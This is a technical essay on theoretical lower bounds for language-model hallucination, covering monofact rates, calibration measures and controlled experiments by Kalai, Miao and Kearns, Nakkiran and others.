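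Independence helps little if a single unseen question has a high probability. The proof therefore has to show that any question much more common than about $(\ln n)/n$ almost certainly appears in the training data, which is why the sampling term contains a logarithm. The original bound is tighter for facts with enough false versions, such as lunches, because its sampling term is only about 0.006 for a million examples.

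Much of the gap between 0.06 and 0.20 comes from looseness in the proof. Kalai and colleagues also construct a model with a $\delta$ of zero that memorises every answer it has seen and, on other questions, either outputs "I don't know" or guesses uniformly. For a million examples, its hallucination rate is at most about 0.21. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, keeps the same bound and constants.

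The calibration term disappears when every question has exactly one valid response and the model isn't allowed to answer "I don't know". If each of these questions has at least $C$ options, there is a threshold at which the hallucination rate is at least $2(1-1/C)$ times the classifier's misclassification rate. For example, if each question has four options and the misclassification rate is at least 20% at every threshold, the model must answer at least 30% of the questions wrongly.

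Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a trigram model that has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind". The model uses only the last two words, "out of", so it gives each ending the same probability in both cases. Every threshold on these probabilities misclassifies half the test, and the model is wrong at least half the time.

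### What changes in free text

The auditor's task is easy for formatted birthdays because the model can compute a date's probability in one pass, and there are exactly 364 wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues expect even more hallucinations when a fact can be worded in several ways. Their classification bound still holds if we apply it to strings rather than factoids, with $E$ as the set of all false strings. One pass still gives each string's probability, but the bound can become much weaker.

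Suppose that each date has 1,000 wordings. One common wording accounts for half of all statements, and the other 999 share the rest equally. A model that has never seen a person's birthday guesses uniformly among the dates and uses each wording as often as real text does. There are 364,000 false strings, so the threshold is about 2.7 in a million. The common wording of each date has a probability of about 1,400 in a million, which is above the threshold, while each rare wording has a probability of about 1.4 in a million, which is below it.

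The classifier therefore accepts anything in the common wording, whatever the date. It misclassifies only about a quarter of the test, and nearly all of its errors are true statements in rare wordings. The floor on the hallucination rate drops to about 0.50, although the model is still wrong 99.7% of the time. If the common wording accounted for 95% of statements, the floor would be about 0.05. $\delta$ is zero in both cases, so the auditor's measurement would not reveal the problem.

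Grouping the wordings into factoids restores the strength of the bound, but the auditor then has to add up the probabilities of each factoid's wordings. A date with a total probability of 0.004 is above the threshold of 1/364, but if two wordings share that probability equally, each is below it. The sum doesn't have to be exact, because the auditor only needs to know which side of the threshold it is on. For a fact to which the model assigns a high probability, finding one wording with a probability of 0.1 is enough.

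Sampling is much harder when the model's probability is close to the threshold. A model that guesses uniformly gives each date a probability of 1/365, and the threshold is 1/364. An auditor would need to sample about 48 million answers just to make the standard error as small as the gap between them. With a canonical answer format, the auditor can compute the probability directly instead.

Not knowing the number of errors, $|E|$, is a smaller obstacle. The proof works with any threshold of at least $1/|E|$, as long as we replace the term $|V|/|E|$ with $|V|$ times the threshold, so it is safe to underestimate $|E|$. The spreading model's world had about a trillion false factoids and 1.3 million true ones, so with a threshold of one in a billion, the replacement term would be only 0.0013.

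Overestimating the number of false factoids can produce large errors. If we assumed ten trillion, the threshold would fall below the probability that the spreading model assigns to unseen factoids. The classifier would then accept everything and get half of the test wrong, and the formula would give a hallucination rate of nearly 1, when the actual rate is just under 0.20.

For open-ended requests, such as a biography, Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood. This fits the theorem, but the probability of a text falls quickly with its length. An accurate 300-word biography is far less probable than most false ten-word sentences, so a single probability threshold would mainly separate long texts from short ones.

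### A bound that uses only the training data

Miao and Kearns wanted a version of the original bound that doesn't require knowledge of $p$. They sort factoids into the equal-width bins and compare the model's share of each bin with the share of the training examples, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two histograms with shares $a_B$ and $b_B$, the KL divergence is

$$\sum_B a_B\ln\frac{a_B}{b_B}.$$

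It is zero if the histograms are identical and grows as they move apart. Let $D_S$ be the divergence for the training sample $S$. Their Theorem 2 then has the form

$$g(H)\;\ge\;\widehat{MF}-\sqrt{\frac{D_S}{2}}-\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(2/\eta)}{2n}}-\dots,$$

where $b$ is the number of bins and the dots stand for sparsity and sampling terms like those in the original bound.

The proof uses the fact that the distance between the histograms of $p$ and $g$ is at most the distance from $p$ to the training sample plus the distance from the sample to $g$. The term with $b$ limits the distance from $p$ to the sample. There are $2^b$ sets of bins, and Hoeffding's inequality makes it unlikely that the sample is far off on any of them. Pinsker's inequality limits the distance from the sample to $g$, because it states that total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence.

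For two bins with shares of 0.80 and 0.20 in the sample and 0.78 and 0.22 in the model's output, the KL divergence is about 0.0012. The bound then subtracts about 0.024, while the total variation distance is 0.02. Anyone with both histograms can use the total variation distance directly and get a floor at least as high, so using the KL divergence does not make the bound more accurate.

The printed theorem also omits the allowance $\varepsilon$ that Kalai and Vempala's Lemma 7 requires for equal-width bins. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, including it would lower the floor by 0.1, or by 0.026 with the tighter allowance.

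This omission probably matters less in practice than those figures suggest. Averaging within a bin matters only if it moves probability between seen and unseen factoids, and it can move a lot only in bins that hold similar numbers of both. When unseen factoids vastly outnumber seen ones, those bins contain very few of the unseen factoids.

### Training examples and fresh examples

Comparing a model with its own training examples causes a far more serious problem. The repeating model only copies training examples, so its output has exactly the same distribution as the training data. Every training example is above the threshold, and so is everything the model generates, so $\delta$ is zero. The same share of training examples and of model outputs falls in each bin, so the KL divergence is also zero.

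The repeating model never hallucinates, but with a million training examples and a monofact rate of 0.20, the classification bound would then require a hallucination rate of about 0.20, and the KL bound with 200 bins would require about 0.185.

The contradiction disappears when $\delta$ is measured on fresh examples from $p$. About 20% of them state facts that the training data don't contain. The repeating model gives these facts zero probability, so $p(A)$ is about 0.80 while $g(A)$ is 1. This makes $\delta$ about 0.20, so the bound doesn't require the model to hallucinate.

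The table compares three models in the same hypothetical world. The mixed model copies the spreading model half the time and the repeating model the other half. For simplicity, the missing mass is exactly 0.20 and the figures omit the small terms.

| | Spreading | Mixed | Repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual hallucination rate | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| δ on training examples | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Floor if we use that δ | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
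| δ on fresh examples | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Floor if we use that δ | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |

On training examples, $\delta$ equals the hallucination rate, because every training example is above the threshold and everything the model generates below it is false. The supposed floor is therefore highest for the model that hallucinates least, and it is wrong for any mixture that hallucinates less than 10% of the time. On fresh examples, the floor matches the actual rate for all three models.

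The repeating model does not contradict the proof by Kalai and colleagues. They define $\delta$ with probabilities under $p$, as does the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Neither proof excludes the repeating model or needs to, because the model's true $\delta$ is about 0.20. The paper itself mentions such a model as one that makes no errors but does not match the distribution of real text.

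The remark about the auditor could be misread because it recommends comparing the model's output with "training samples" drawn from $p$. These could be the actual training examples or new draws from the same distribution, but the theorem applies only to new draws.

Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo also check the bound on a model that outputs random training data, and find that $\delta$ is zero and the bound holds. In their example, however, the training data include every valid statement, so there are no unseen facts. The conflict appears only when the training data are incomplete.

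The theorem by Miao and Kearns is more vulnerable because it uses the training sample explicitly. The term with $b$ limits sampling error only if the bins are fixed before the sample is drawn, but here the bins depend on $g$, which depends on the sample. For the repeating model, the bin for zero probability holds about 20% of real text but, by construction, none of the training examples. With a million examples and 200 bins, the term allows for an error of only about 0.008. The paper's main text states no condition that rules this case out, but the full proof and some additional assumptions are in a supplementary appendix.

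Replacing the training sample with a fresh one fixes this step. For the repeating model, the KL divergence is then infinite if the fresh sample comes first in the formula and about 0.22 if the model comes first, and either value removes the floor.

The repair also requires a bin for factoids with zero probability. Kalai and Vempala include one, but it is missing from the bins printed by Miao and Kearns. Without it, the comparison leaves out the fresh facts that the repeating model never generates. Half the sum of the differences could then be as low as 0.10 instead of 0.20, and the bound would again require hallucinations that never occur.

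The choice of sample matters more when a real model has memorised more of its training data. A developer with held-out text can check this by comparing the shares of training and held-out examples that are above the threshold. A large difference means the training examples can't stand in for $p$.

Using a single threshold instead of many bins reduces the allowance for sampling error, which matters because fresh examples are harder to get than training examples. With 10,000 fresh facts and 99% confidence, the allowance is about 0.085 for 200 bins and about 0.018 for the two bins a single threshold creates.

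## Measuring calibration on questions and separate claims

Most studies of calibration in language models measure something easier to estimate than the miscalibration in the hallucination bound. They ask a model questions with known answers, attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each answer, and check whether, for example, answers with a confidence of about 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. This doesn't require samples of real text or access to the training data.

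The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compute

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{N_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{average confidence}_b-\text{accuracy}_b\bigr|,$$

where $N_b$ of the $N$ answers fall in bin $b$. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have an average confidence of 0.90 and 45 of them are right, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.50 and 20 are right. The confident answers are right only 75% of the time, a gap of 0.15, and the others have no gap. The calibration error is therefore 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09.

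Miscalibration and calibration error both compare averages within bins. Miscalibration compares the model's probabilities with frequencies in text, while calibration error compares confidence with correctness. The calibration error depends heavily on where the confidence comes from.

### Option and token probabilities

Multiple-choice tests give the simplest measure of confidence. The prompt contains a question and four options labelled A to D, and one pass of the model gives the probability of each letter as the next token. If B has a probability of 0.7, the model's confidence in B is 0.7. Each answer is a single letter, so researchers don't have to decide which wordings mean the same thing and add up their probabilities.

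The best-known example is OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4, which show that reinforcement learning made a well-calibrated base model less calibrated. Kalai and Vempala reprinted the plots with a note that a multiple-choice test doesn't measure the generative calibration they study. *SupportCal* (2026) finds a similar pattern in newer models. On MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, the base models are generally better calibrated than their post-trained versions.

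The method works only because the tester supplies the options. A model may pick 7 November from a list of four dates even if it would almost never produce that date by itself.

For free-form answers, a common substitute is the average probability of the answer's tokens. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) computed this average twice for answers written by post-trained models, once with the model that wrote the answer and once with its base model. The table shows the calibration error on two question sets, TriviaQA and SQuAD.

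| Model that wrote the answers | TriviaQA, own probabilities | TriviaQA, base model's probabilities | SQuAD, own probabilities | SQuAD, base model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.21 |

The base model's probabilities are better calibrated in every row, but on SQuAD they are still far from accurate. The average of the token probabilities also differs from the probability of the answer. The five-token text in the earlier example has a probability of about 4%, but its average token probability is 60%.

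### Agreement among repeated answers

Asking a model the same question many times gives a measure of confidence based on its behavior, namely how often it gives each answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, which contains 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer. They asked several OpenAI models each question 100 times and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model, and the two were roughly equal for o1-preview, the best calibrated.

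That test grouped answers by matching strings. Counting "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" separately can only lower the frequency of the top answer, so an overconfident model may look better calibrated than it is.

The choice of questions has the opposite effect. SimpleQA kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. Suppose such a model is perfectly calibrated and gives its top answer 80% of the time on a set of questions. Where the top answer is right, all four sampled answers are right on about 41% of the questions, and those are discarded, while almost none are discarded where the top answer is wrong. The top answer is then right on only about 70% of the remaining questions, so the model looks overconfident by 10 percentage points.

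Nakkiran and colleagues carried out a much larger study. They tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The questions came from SimpleQA, TriviaQA and two sets of maths problems: GSM8K, at primary-school level, and OpenMathInstruct-2, which is mostly at competition level. The procedure for each model was as follows:

1. Take up to 10,000 questions from each dataset and put five worked examples before each one.
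2. Sample 50 answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered.
3. Group the answers by meaning with the collapsing function.
4. Record the share of the 50 answers in the largest group (the semantic confidence) and whether that group's answer is right.
5. Compare confidence with accuracy across all the questions, using a smoothed version of the calibration error that behaves much like one with bins 0.05 wide.

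Nakkiran and colleagues repeated this for base and post-trained models and for three styles of answer: a word or phrase, a full sentence, and, for the maths problems only, step-by-step reasoning. This came to over 650 evaluations.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters did about as well as large ones, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

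A comparison of three related models suggests that the type of training affects calibration. The base model, Mistral 7B, was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version trained further on example answers with the same log-loss used in pretraining. A version also trained with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the answers people prefer, was significantly miscalibrated.

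Step-by-step reasoning made even base models poorly calibrated on maths problems, because they became underconfident. If 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right number and the other 20 reach different wrong ones, the most common answer is right, but its semantic confidence is only 60%. This happened so often on GSM8K that accuracy was close to 100% while confidence was well below it. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

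Fifty samples are enough for most of these questions because a question makes some answers very likely. But 50 samples overstate low confidence. If a model guesses a birthday uniformly from 365 dates, its true confidence in any date is 0.3%. In 50 guesses, some date will almost certainly come up twice, just as two people in a group of 50 almost always share a birthday. The measured confidence in that date is then about 4%, so a perfectly calibrated guesser looks slightly overconfident.

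### Why pretraining might calibrate answers

Pretraining never rewards a model for being calibrated about meanings. The explanation that Nakkiran and colleagues offer starts from a model that is miscalibrated. Suppose that on all the questions where its top answer has 70% of the probability, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Multiplying the probability of every wording of the top answer by about 0.64, and then rescaling, brings its total down to 60%. The expected log-loss on these questions falls by

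$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}\approx 0.023\text{ nats per question.}$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment of this kind can lower its expected loss on them. The adjustment may scale the top answer's probability by a different factor at each level of confidence. The argument about $\delta$, which rescales the outputs above a threshold, has the same form but uses the set $A$ instead of the top answer.

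A language model can't adjust the probability of a whole answer directly, because it writes one token at a time. Suppose the top answer to a question is Paris, and the model begins with "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's" 50% of the time and "Rome" 10% of the time. After "It's", it names Paris 60% of the time, so the total probability of Paris is 70%. To lower this to 60%, the model must multiply the probability of "Paris" by 0.64 and that of "It's" by 0.79, then rescale all three probabilities to sum to 100%. The factor for "It's" is closer to 1 because many answers that begin this way name another city. The resulting probabilities of "Paris", "It's" and "Rome" are about 34%, 52% and 13%.

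To make this adjustment, the model needs an internal estimate of the probability that it will answer "Paris" after each possible beginning. It doesn't need to estimate whether that answer is correct. If this probability is easy to compute, the model should already have learned the adjustment in pretraining, because it is an easy way to reduce the loss. If the model can't predict its own answer, as in a long calculation, the adjustment is hard to learn and the miscalibration can persist.

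The researchers tested this by adding a small trainable component to each of five Qwen2.5 base models. They trained it to predict the distribution of the model's own 50 answers to a GSM8K question from the question alone. Calibration was good where the predictions were accurate. Prediction and calibration were both poor for step-by-step answers, and for the smallest model when it answered in full sentences.

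Only the link between calibration and loss is fully proved. The explanation also assumes that pretraining finds every easy improvement, which is supported by proofs of weaker statements and by these experiments. It requires the test questions to resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues wouldn't be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The explanation covers only the top answer, because calibrating the probabilities of all possible answers at once requires too many adjustments to learn.

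### Confidence in the model's own words

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, and many developers don't give outsiders access to token probabilities. Researchers can use less compute by asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that models consistently overstated their confidence, and studies from 2026 show that newer models often still do.

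*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90 to 100%. In one part of the test, the 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5%, but 82.9% were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its answers over more levels of confidence.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts about much harder questions. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Of the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, it forecast that it would settle about 54, but it settled nine. The forecasts still helped to rank the problems, since it settled four of the 17 it had given at least a 75% chance and five of the other 70.

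Multiple-choice results are more favourable. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 questions, some of which could be answered only by someone who had been at a particular place and time. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest score, 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

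The Brier score mixes accuracy with calibration. The random guesser is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.1875, while a model that is always right and always has 90% confidence scores 0.01, even though it is underconfident by 10 points. The scores from *ConfidenceBench* therefore can't be compared with calibration errors from other studies.

Measured calibration can depend as much on the questions as on the model. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, asked twelve models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-3, for their confidence on several datasets. On SimpleQA, the calibration error ranged from 49% to 84%. On MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, it was close to zero for the larger models. A single calibration figure for a model would hide this difference.

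### Scores for the claims in a long answer

When an answer contains dozens of claims, researchers split it up and give each claim its own confidence. Zhang and colleagues did this with seven post-trained models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families. The models wrote biographies of 500 people and long answers on other topics from two more datasets, LongFact and WildHallu. GPT-4o split the texts into claims and checked each one against Wikipedia and Google search results.

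They compared five ways of obtaining a confidence. Two use extra answers to the same prompt:

- **Support:** the share of the extra answers that support the claim.
- **Support against conflict:** the same share, but ignoring answers that don't mention the matter.

The other three ask the model about its own claim:

- **True or false, claim alone:** the probability the model gives to "True" when it sees only the claim.
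- **True or false, with context:** the same probability when the model also sees the original passage or prompt.
- **Rating:** a number from 0 to 10 that the model writes.

The table shows Llama 3 8B's calibration error in percent. The first figure is for separate claims and the second is for whole responses, where the target for each response is the share of its claims that are true.

| Source of confidence | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallu |
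|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 10.0 / 5.6 | 8.5 / 3.0 | 11.1 / 7.8 |
| Support against conflict | 37.4 / 35.8 | 12.6 / 11.6 | 21.9 / 22.0 |
| True or false, claim alone | 32.6 / 27.2 | 14.3 / 8.7 | 19.2 / 14.4 |
| True or false, with context | 35.5 / 34.0 | 11.9 / 5.6 | 12.5 / 9.5 |
| Rating | 26.8 / 25.7 | 3.5 / 2.9 | 5.3 / 3.6 |

Calibration error is larger for separate claims than for whole responses in all but one case. One likely reason is that a response can contain some overconfident claims and some underconfident ones, and these errors partly cancel when we measure only the whole response. Opposite errors also partly cancel within wide confidence bins.

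The support method was the most reliable overall, with errors between 6% and 14% for the three smaller models in the study's main results. But for Llama 3 8B, the rating did better than the support method on LongFact and WildHallu, and much worse on biographies. Zhang and colleagues also found that combining a method based on extra answers with one that asks the model worked better than combining two methods of the same type.

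Researchers have more recently tried to correct these scores or to train models to produce better ones. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) combines agreement among samples with the model's checks of its own claims, then adjusts the result. This method lowered calibration error on factual questions for six models, including GPT-4o, but failed on questions with false premises. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes training a model to list its claims and its confidence in each while it reasons, so that doubtful claims can be left out of the final answer.

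### From phrases to calibrated probabilities

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, proposes a more formal way to convert probabilities of wordings into probabilities of meanings. The method, called a semantic map, lists a few possible states and the phrases that express each one. If a model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, the state "urgent" gets 0.60. Phrases that fit no state go into a remainder.

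The 0.60 measures the model's language, and Dixon doesn't treat it as the probability that the patient needs urgent care. In a second step, Dixon fits a correction on cases where an independent source gives the right probabilities. In the example, the corrected probability of "urgent" is 0.51.

Dixon also bounds the error from grouping and scoring phrases. If these errors add up to at most $e$, and the listed phrases cover at least a share $m$ of the model's probability, the state probabilities before correction are off by at most $2e/m$ in total. With $e=0.03$, the bound is 0.075 when the phrases cover 80% of the probability and 0.30 when they cover 20%.

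In one experiment, the method chose the correct market outlook from four options for 88.5% of 200 financial records, compared with 81.5% when the same model wrote out its probabilities as numbers. In another, two small OpenAI models were given evidence from simulated cases whose exact probabilities were known. The spread of the predicted probabilities had no correlation with the true uncertainty before correction, but a correlation of 0.74 afterward. Rewording the prompt rarely mattered, but placing the evidence before the definitions of the states shifted the result noticeably in 19 to 29% of cases.

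The simulated cases allowed only three answer codes, which held nearly all of the model's probability. A fact in free text has no fixed list of phrasings, so the share $m$ of probability covered would be unknown and possibly small. The correction also needs trusted probabilities to fit to. For the hallucination bound, these would be the frequencies of facts in real text, which a measurer doesn't have.

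Using any corrected score in the bound has a further problem. Dixon's correction changes an estimate, and the method of Tan and colleagues replaces one model's scores with another's, but neither changes what the model writes. Both therefore leave $g$, which miscalibration depends on, the same. Stated confidence is even less directly related to $g$, since a model could say "60%" instead of "95%" after every answer without changing how often it generates any factoid.

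### Calibrated answers from a miscalibrated generator

Even a perfect score on questions is weak evidence about miscalibration, because the tester chooses the questions. Suppose that in the hypothetical world with a monofact rate of 0.20, a model answers every question about Alexa Wilkins's lunch correctly and with certainty, and answers "I don't know" to questions about anyone else. Without a prompt, it writes only about this lunch, even though the lunch accounts for just eight in a million of the facts in real text.

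All its answers are right and its confidence is always 100%, so its calibration error is zero. As a generator, it puts all its probability on one fact that makes up 0.000008 of real text, and none on the facts that make up the rest. Its miscalibration is therefore

$$\tfrac12\bigl(|0.000008-1|+|0.999992-0|\bigr)=0.999992,$$

almost the highest possible value. The theorem allows such a model to have no hallucinations, and it has none. But if we put the calibration error of zero into the bound in place of miscalibration, the bound would require a hallucination rate of about 0.19.

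The same problem can occur in less extreme cases. Suppose half the facts in real text are about athletes and half about doctors, all equally common. If a model has learned every fact but writes about athletes 80% of the time, its miscalibration is 0.30. No question about a particular athlete or doctor would reveal this miscalibration.

Scoring only the top answer leaves out another part of $g$. Suppose a model and real text both give birthdays for the same 100 people, covering each person equally often, and real text is always correct. For each person, the model gives one date 60% of the time and a second date 40% of the time. The more common date is right for 60 of the 100 people, and the second date is never right. Semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated, since the top answers all have 60% confidence and 60% of them are right. But the second dates make up 40% of the model's output and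 never appear in real text, while the correct dates for the other 40 people make up 40% of real text and never appear in the model's output. Miscalibration is therefore 0.40, and the model is wrong 64% of the time.

Calibrating a model to correctness can also conflict with calibrating it to frequency. Suppose one in ten biographies of a politician mentions that she once chaired a parish council, and a model includes this true claim in one in ten of the biographies it writes, exactly matching real text. The support method of Zhang and colleagues would give the claim a confidence of about 10%, which is far too low when tested against correctness. To pass that test, the model would have to mention the parish council every time, which would make it less calibrated as a generator.

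The two standards agree on a question if it has one correct answer and real text always gives that answer. SimpleQA's questions come close to meeting the first condition, because their writers excluded questions with several defensible answers. Real text often doesn't meet the second, because it contains errors and people sometimes write that they don't know.

A well-calibrated generator can also appear miscalibrated on questions. In the world with six factoids, the model had zero miscalibration and gave A and B a probability of 0.3 each and the others 0.1 each. If the only possible answers to one question are A and the false D, and the only possible answers to another are B and the false E, the model answers A to the first question 75% of the time and B to the second 75% of the time. A and B are both right, so its calibration error on these two questions is 0.25.

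### What the answers do show about generation

The study by Nakkiran and colleagues is still the best evidence that training on log-loss can calibrate a model's probabilities over meanings. Before it, it was reasonable to think that base models, like trigram models, were calibrated only on tokens. The study makes low miscalibration in base models more plausible, at least for facts that a prompt asks about directly.

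Their explanation may carry over to unprompted text, but less easily. If a bin of factoids is more probable in real text than under the model, the model could lower its loss by making every text that states one of them more likely. Because it generates text token by token, it would have to predict from the beginning of a text how likely the text is to state a factoid from that bin. A bin can contain a footballer's birthday, what someone had for lunch and the date of a council meeting, which have nothing in common except their probability under the model. Such a prediction seems much harder to learn than the answer to a trivia question, and the experiments with questions don't test whether models learn it.

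In these studies, preference training often made answers overconfident, so even if someone measured a base model's miscalibration, the figure wouldn't apply to the assistant built from it. This overconfidence fits Kalai and Vempala's view that models lose some calibration when developers reduce their hallucinations. It doesn't confirm the view, because none of the studies measured both the hallucination rate and the miscalibration of freely generated text.

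Question-based experiments are closer to the setting of the bound that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved for prompts in 2025, since that bound concerns answers to questions. To measure $\delta$, its calibration gap at a single probability threshold, researchers would have to draw the questions from the same source as the training data, keep every sampled answer instead of only the most common one, and compare the answers with the responses in real text, including "I don't know". They would also need direct access to the probabilities or more than 50 samples per question, because the threshold for birthdays, for example, is 1/364, while the smallest nonzero share measurable with 50 samples is 1/50.

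## Tests of the bound on models trained on controlled data

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing the facts themselves. If they write a list of true statements, give each a frequency and draw the training data from that list, they know $p$ exactly. Any statement missing from the list is false, and a canonical format makes it easy to tell facts apart and to compute the model's probability for each.

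Miao and Kearns built two such worlds for their February 2026 *PNAS* study, one made of film records and the other of biographies.

### Film records in a bigram model

A bigram model predicts each item from the one before it, using counts from its training data. Miao and Kearns trained bigram models, each on 10,000 film records with six parts. They treated each whole record as one factoid, which fits Kalai and Vempala's assumption that each document states at most one. This standard is strict, because a model that got each part right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would get only 53% of its records right.

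To vary the monofact rate, Miao and Kearns drew the records' frequency weights from Pareto distributions. With shape $a$, the share of records with a weight above $x$ is $x^{-a}$ for $x \ge 1$. With a shape of 1, one record in 100 has a weight above 100, so a few records take up much of the training data and relatively few appear exactly once. With a shape of 4, only one record in 100 million does, so the weights are much more equal and a sample from a long list contains many records that appear once.

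The hallucination rate rose from about 0% to 50% as the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%. If the bound holds, miscalibration must be at least the monofact rate minus the sum of the hallucination rate, the sampling term and the sparsity term. With 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, the sampling term is 0.062. The table assumes that the hallucination rate rises linearly with the monofact rate and that false records outnumber true ones by enough to make the sparsity term negligible.

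| Monofact rate | Hallucination rate | Lowest miscalibration the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.31 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

At high monofact rates, the bigram models can't have been close to calibrated. When every training record appears only once, almost every further record from the same source would be new to the model, so a calibrated model would put nearly all its probability on unseen records. Only half the records these models generated were false. Since a model rarely generates a true unseen record by chance, most of the other half must have been copies of training records.

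In the first version of their study, from 2025, Miao and Kearns plotted miscalibration against the monofact rate and found that miscalibration was low when the monofact rate was low, as expected from the table.

That version also tested other frequency distributions. With a normal or Poisson distribution, most records have similar frequencies, and the monofact rate stayed between about 70% and 90% whatever the settings. Its correlation with hallucination was much weaker. This may only reflect the narrow range, since noise can hide a trend over 20 percentage points that would be obvious between 0% and 100%. The evidence that hallucination rises steadily with the monofact rate therefore comes from distributions with a long tail, such as Pareto and the similar Zipf distribution.

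### Repeating some records on purpose

Miao and Kearns also changed miscalibration without changing the monofact rate. They used a method they call selective upweighting, in which they added the counts from some of the training records to the bigram model a second time and rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1.

A small example shows why it works. Suppose the only true records are "Film A, 1994, drama" and "Film B, 1994, comedy", equally common in real text, and the model has seen each once. It starts with either film half the time. After "1994" it has no memory of the film, so it writes "drama" or "comedy" with equal probability, and half its records combine the wrong film and genre. All four possible records have a probability of 0.25, so they share one bin and miscalibration is zero. Extra copies of the record for Film A change this:

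| Copies of A | Copies of B | Hallucination rate | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 44% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1 | 17% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 0 |

Each extra copy of Film A's record makes both "Film A" and "drama" more likely, so the model pairs them more often and writes Film B's single record less often. With ten copies of A's record, the model writes B's correct record less than 1% of the time. Doubling the number of copies of both records has no effect, because the rescaling cancels it.

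The bigram experiments in the first version showed the same pattern. Miao and Kearns duplicated each model's 5,000 training records in steps of about 312. Miscalibration rose sharply at the first step, when only 6% of the records had a second copy, and stayed high for a while. Hallucination fell, by up to half when the monofact rate was high. As the duplicated share approached 100%, both returned to their starting levels.

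The monofact rate is constant here because it is counted on the original data, before the experimenter adds copies. The Good-Turing estimate assumes independent draws from $p$. The added copies aren't draws from $p$, so they provide no information about how many facts the model has yet to see, and the missing mass stays the same. If 10,000 records each appear once and 500 of them get a second copy, only 9,500 of the 10,500 examples are still monofacts, and counting the copies would put the rate at 0.90. For the same reason, a developer who removes or adds duplicates can change the apparent monofact rate without changing the missing mass, which is what the theorem concerns.

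### Biographies and transformers

A bigram model predicts each item from only the previous one, so the tests on transformers matter more. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned versions of Google's T5 and OpenAI's GPT-2 on 10,000 synthetic biographies, with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Researchers often use invented biographies for such experiments because the people in them can't have appeared in the pretraining data, and because small models trained on them store and use facts in much the same way as large ones.

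In T5-small, the smallest version of T5, repeating 5% of the examples late in training raised miscalibration and cut the hallucination rate by about 40% in relative terms. Accuracy stayed at the level it had reached before the repetition, so the model made fewer false statements without having learned more facts. Under ordinary training without repetition, accuracy gradually improved while hallucination stayed high.

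Miao and Kearns therefore question the practice of removing every duplicate from training data. The recipe isn't settled, though, because timing had the opposite effect in GPT-2. It also requires the repeated examples to be true, which is guaranteed in an invented world. On the web, a developer would first have to work out which 5% of the data is worth repeating.

The biographies come in four templates, so the sum over wordings, which is intractable for free text, has only four terms. Scoring one template instead of all four would be harmless if the model used them equally. Each measured probability would be a quarter of its true value, so with $\varepsilon=0.1$ every fact would move down by about 13 bins, and the two histograms would shift together.

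A monofact appears in only one template, so scoring all biographies in the same template can distort their relative probabilities. Suppose a model gives each of two monofact biographies a total probability of one in 10,000, with 97% of it on the template used in training and 1% on each of the other three. If the two were written in different templates, scoring both in the first one's template would make the first appear 97 times as probable as the second and put them 43 bins apart. Summing the probabilities over all four templates removes this error and takes four passes per biography.

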